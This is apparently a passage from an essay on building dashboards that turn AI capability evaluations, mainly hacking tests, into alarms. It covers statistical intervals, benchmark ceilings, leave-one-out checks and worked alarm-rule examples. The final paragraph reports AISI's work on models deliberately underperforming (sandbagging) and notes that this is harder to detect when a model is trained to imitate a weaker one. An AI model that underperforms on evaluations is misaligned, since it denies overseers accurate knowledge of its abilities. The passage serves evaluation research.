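AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A dashboard that showed only "60%" and "30%" would make the first model look twice as good. With 95% intervals, the dashboard would show roughly 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. Even if the two models were equally good, each with a success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

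Intervals take up space and make a chart harder to read. In the road-salting experiment, though, people made better decisions when they saw the probability of frost, which suggests that readers can use such information. But an interval usually covers only the chance variation in which tasks and attempts a test included. If poor elicitation halves every score, the intervals will be around the wrong values and look just as precise.

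When the best models score close to a test's maximum, the chart needs a different warning. The dashboard can grey out the flat line and label it "can't detect further progress".

Designers can also estimate when a test will need replacing. Suppose that the best model scores 60% and that its odds of success on each question double every four months. The odds are 1.5 now and would be 19 at a score of 95%, so the test has

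$$4 \times \log_2\frac{19}{1.5} \approx 15$$

months left. The replacement should be ready well before then, because testers need to run both versions on the same models to connect the old scores to the new ones. This overlap is the main cost, along with the difficulty of writing harder tests. AISI, which has already reached the limit of its short hacking tasks, is adding new simulated networks and active defences.

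### Recalculating the verdict without each indicator

One way to check whether a single result dominates is to leave out each result in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. AISI did this with the models behind its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out. No single model was responsible for the trend, at least before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which the calculation didn't include.

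However, all the remaining results came from the same tasks with the same token limit. Raising that limit made AISI's trend over the past year about 60% steeper, a much bigger change than leaving out any one model caused. The check has the same weakness when a dashboard contains two near-copies of a test. If the same leaked questions trigger an alarm on both, the verdict stays the same when either one is left out, so it looks robust. Leaving out whole groups of related indicators is therefore a better check than leaving out one at a time.

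Both versions of the check take almost no work once the data are in a spreadsheet. Interpreting a changed verdict is harder. If a model has broken into a well-defended network on its own, removing that result may well turn an alarm into an all-clear, even though the alarm is right. A changed verdict is therefore a reason to inspect the removed result closely rather than ignore it.

### Explaining disagreements

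When indicators conflict, a dashboard's operators can be required to write down which they believe and why. AISI did something similar in its trends report. Open-source models were about four months behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis's general index, but up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested that developers of open models may be optimising more for popular benchmarks, or that their models may struggle more with long tasks.

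Explanations like these are useful because people can test them. If long tasks are the problem, the gap should grow with task length even on new, private tests. If the dashboard had shown only an average of six months, readers would not have seen that there was anything to explain.

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate procedure called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop them from looking only for support for their first idea.

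Dhami, Belton and Mandel published a test of this procedure in 2019. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the procedure didn't follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced the bias it was designed to counter, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported in 2018 that analysts who used the procedure were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. The two papers seem to describe the same analysts, so they are closer to one trial than two. Statistical corrections helped far more. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent with each other and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

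The procedure may do badly because analysts record only whether evidence fits each hypothesis, not how much better it fits one than another. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 7 can occur whether or not a model is dangerous, so an analyst could mark it as consistent with both hypotheses and lose most of its value as evidence.

People who expected to justify their predictions about a student's grades became worse at ignoring irrelevant details, which is a reason not to expect much from written explanations alone. Still, a short explanation is easy to check later if it says which indicator the writer believes is wrong and what result would change the writer's mind.

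### Two invented models

Suppose a dashboard has ten indicators of hacking ability, each on a scale from 0 to 100: six automated tests, two trials with human experts and two records of real use. One of the automated tests is the headline metric. The table shows how two new models compare with their predecessors:

| Change in points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline test | +35 | 0 (at its ceiling) |
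| Five other automated tests | 0 each | 0 each |
| Two trials with experts | 0 each | +20 each |
| Two records of real use | 0 each | +15 each |

An increase of 10 points sets off an alarm. The dashboard could apply this trigger to the headline alone, to a plain average of all ten indicators, or to the average within each group. In the last case, an alarm for the model requires increases in two groups or one direct demonstration of the dangerous ability:

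| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline alone | Alarm (+35) | No alarm (0) |
| Plain average | No alarm (+3.5) | No alarm (+7) |
| Two groups or one demonstration | No alarm (no group reaches +10) | Alarm (+20 and +15) |

If the other indicators are right, the headline gives the wrong impression of both models. The plain average misses model B because six of the ten indicators are automated tests that didn't change. Giving each group equal weight would raise model B's average to 11.7 and set off the alarm, while model A's would be only 1.9. Lowering the plain average's trigger to 5 points would also set off the alarm for model B, but a designer who chose that number after seeing these results would be fitting the rule to them.

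Testers should still find out whether model A's headline questions leaked or the set-up changed, and whether the jump came from a task close to a real attack. If model A had broken into a well-defended network without help, that would count as a direct demonstration and set off the alarm by itself. Model B's usage records also need checking. If they count incidents, the increase might only mean that more people are using the model, just as reported COVID-19 cases can rise because of more testing.

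The two-group rule has a more serious weakness before a model's release, when there are no records of public use. To estimate the effect, assume that the groups are independent, and that each raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Assume also that testers see an apparent demonstration from 30% of dangerous models and 0.3% of harmless ones, independently of the groups:

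| Rule | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After release: two of three groups, or a demonstration | 85% | 3% |
| Before release: both available groups, or a demonstration | 64% | 1% |
| Before release: either available group, or a demonstration | 94% | 19% |

The same rule, applied before release, would miss more than a third of dangerous models. A developer can still delay the release or add safeguards at that stage, so it would often make sense to let either group trigger further testing and to require stronger evidence for costly measures.

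### Checking a dashboard against past models

Designers can test their rules on models that are already out. For each model, they would give the dashboard only the results available when the model was released, record the verdict, and compare it with what people later learned. They should choose the rules using one set of models and test them on another. Otherwise they could choose rules that matched past outcomes only by chance, like a bellwether county that happened to vote for the winner in several elections.

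This works better for false alarms than for misses, because there are many older models that nobody now considers dangerous. If a dashboard raised no alarms for 30 harmless models, its false alarm rate would probably be below 10%. That estimate assumes the 30 models are independent, which successive versions of one company's model are not.

Known dangerous models are much scarcer. Even if there were five and the dashboard had flagged them all, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%:

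$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

A dashboard that detects only 55% of dangerous models would catch five out of five about 5% of the time.

What happened after a release can also mislead reviewers. If an alarm led a developer to add safeguards that worked, no harm would follow, and the alarm would look false. It would also look false if the model was dangerous but nobody happened to misuse it. Reviewers would need to retest the old model with better elicitation instead of counting incidents.

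Testers can create some known cases. AISI told models to underperform, then checked whether its monitoring methods could detect it. Dashboard designers could do the same with a model whose hacking skills they had already measured, and see whether the trials or other evidence still triggered an alarm. Passing this test would be only partly reassuring, because AISI found underperformance harder to detect in a model trained to imitate a weaker one than in a model told to do badly.
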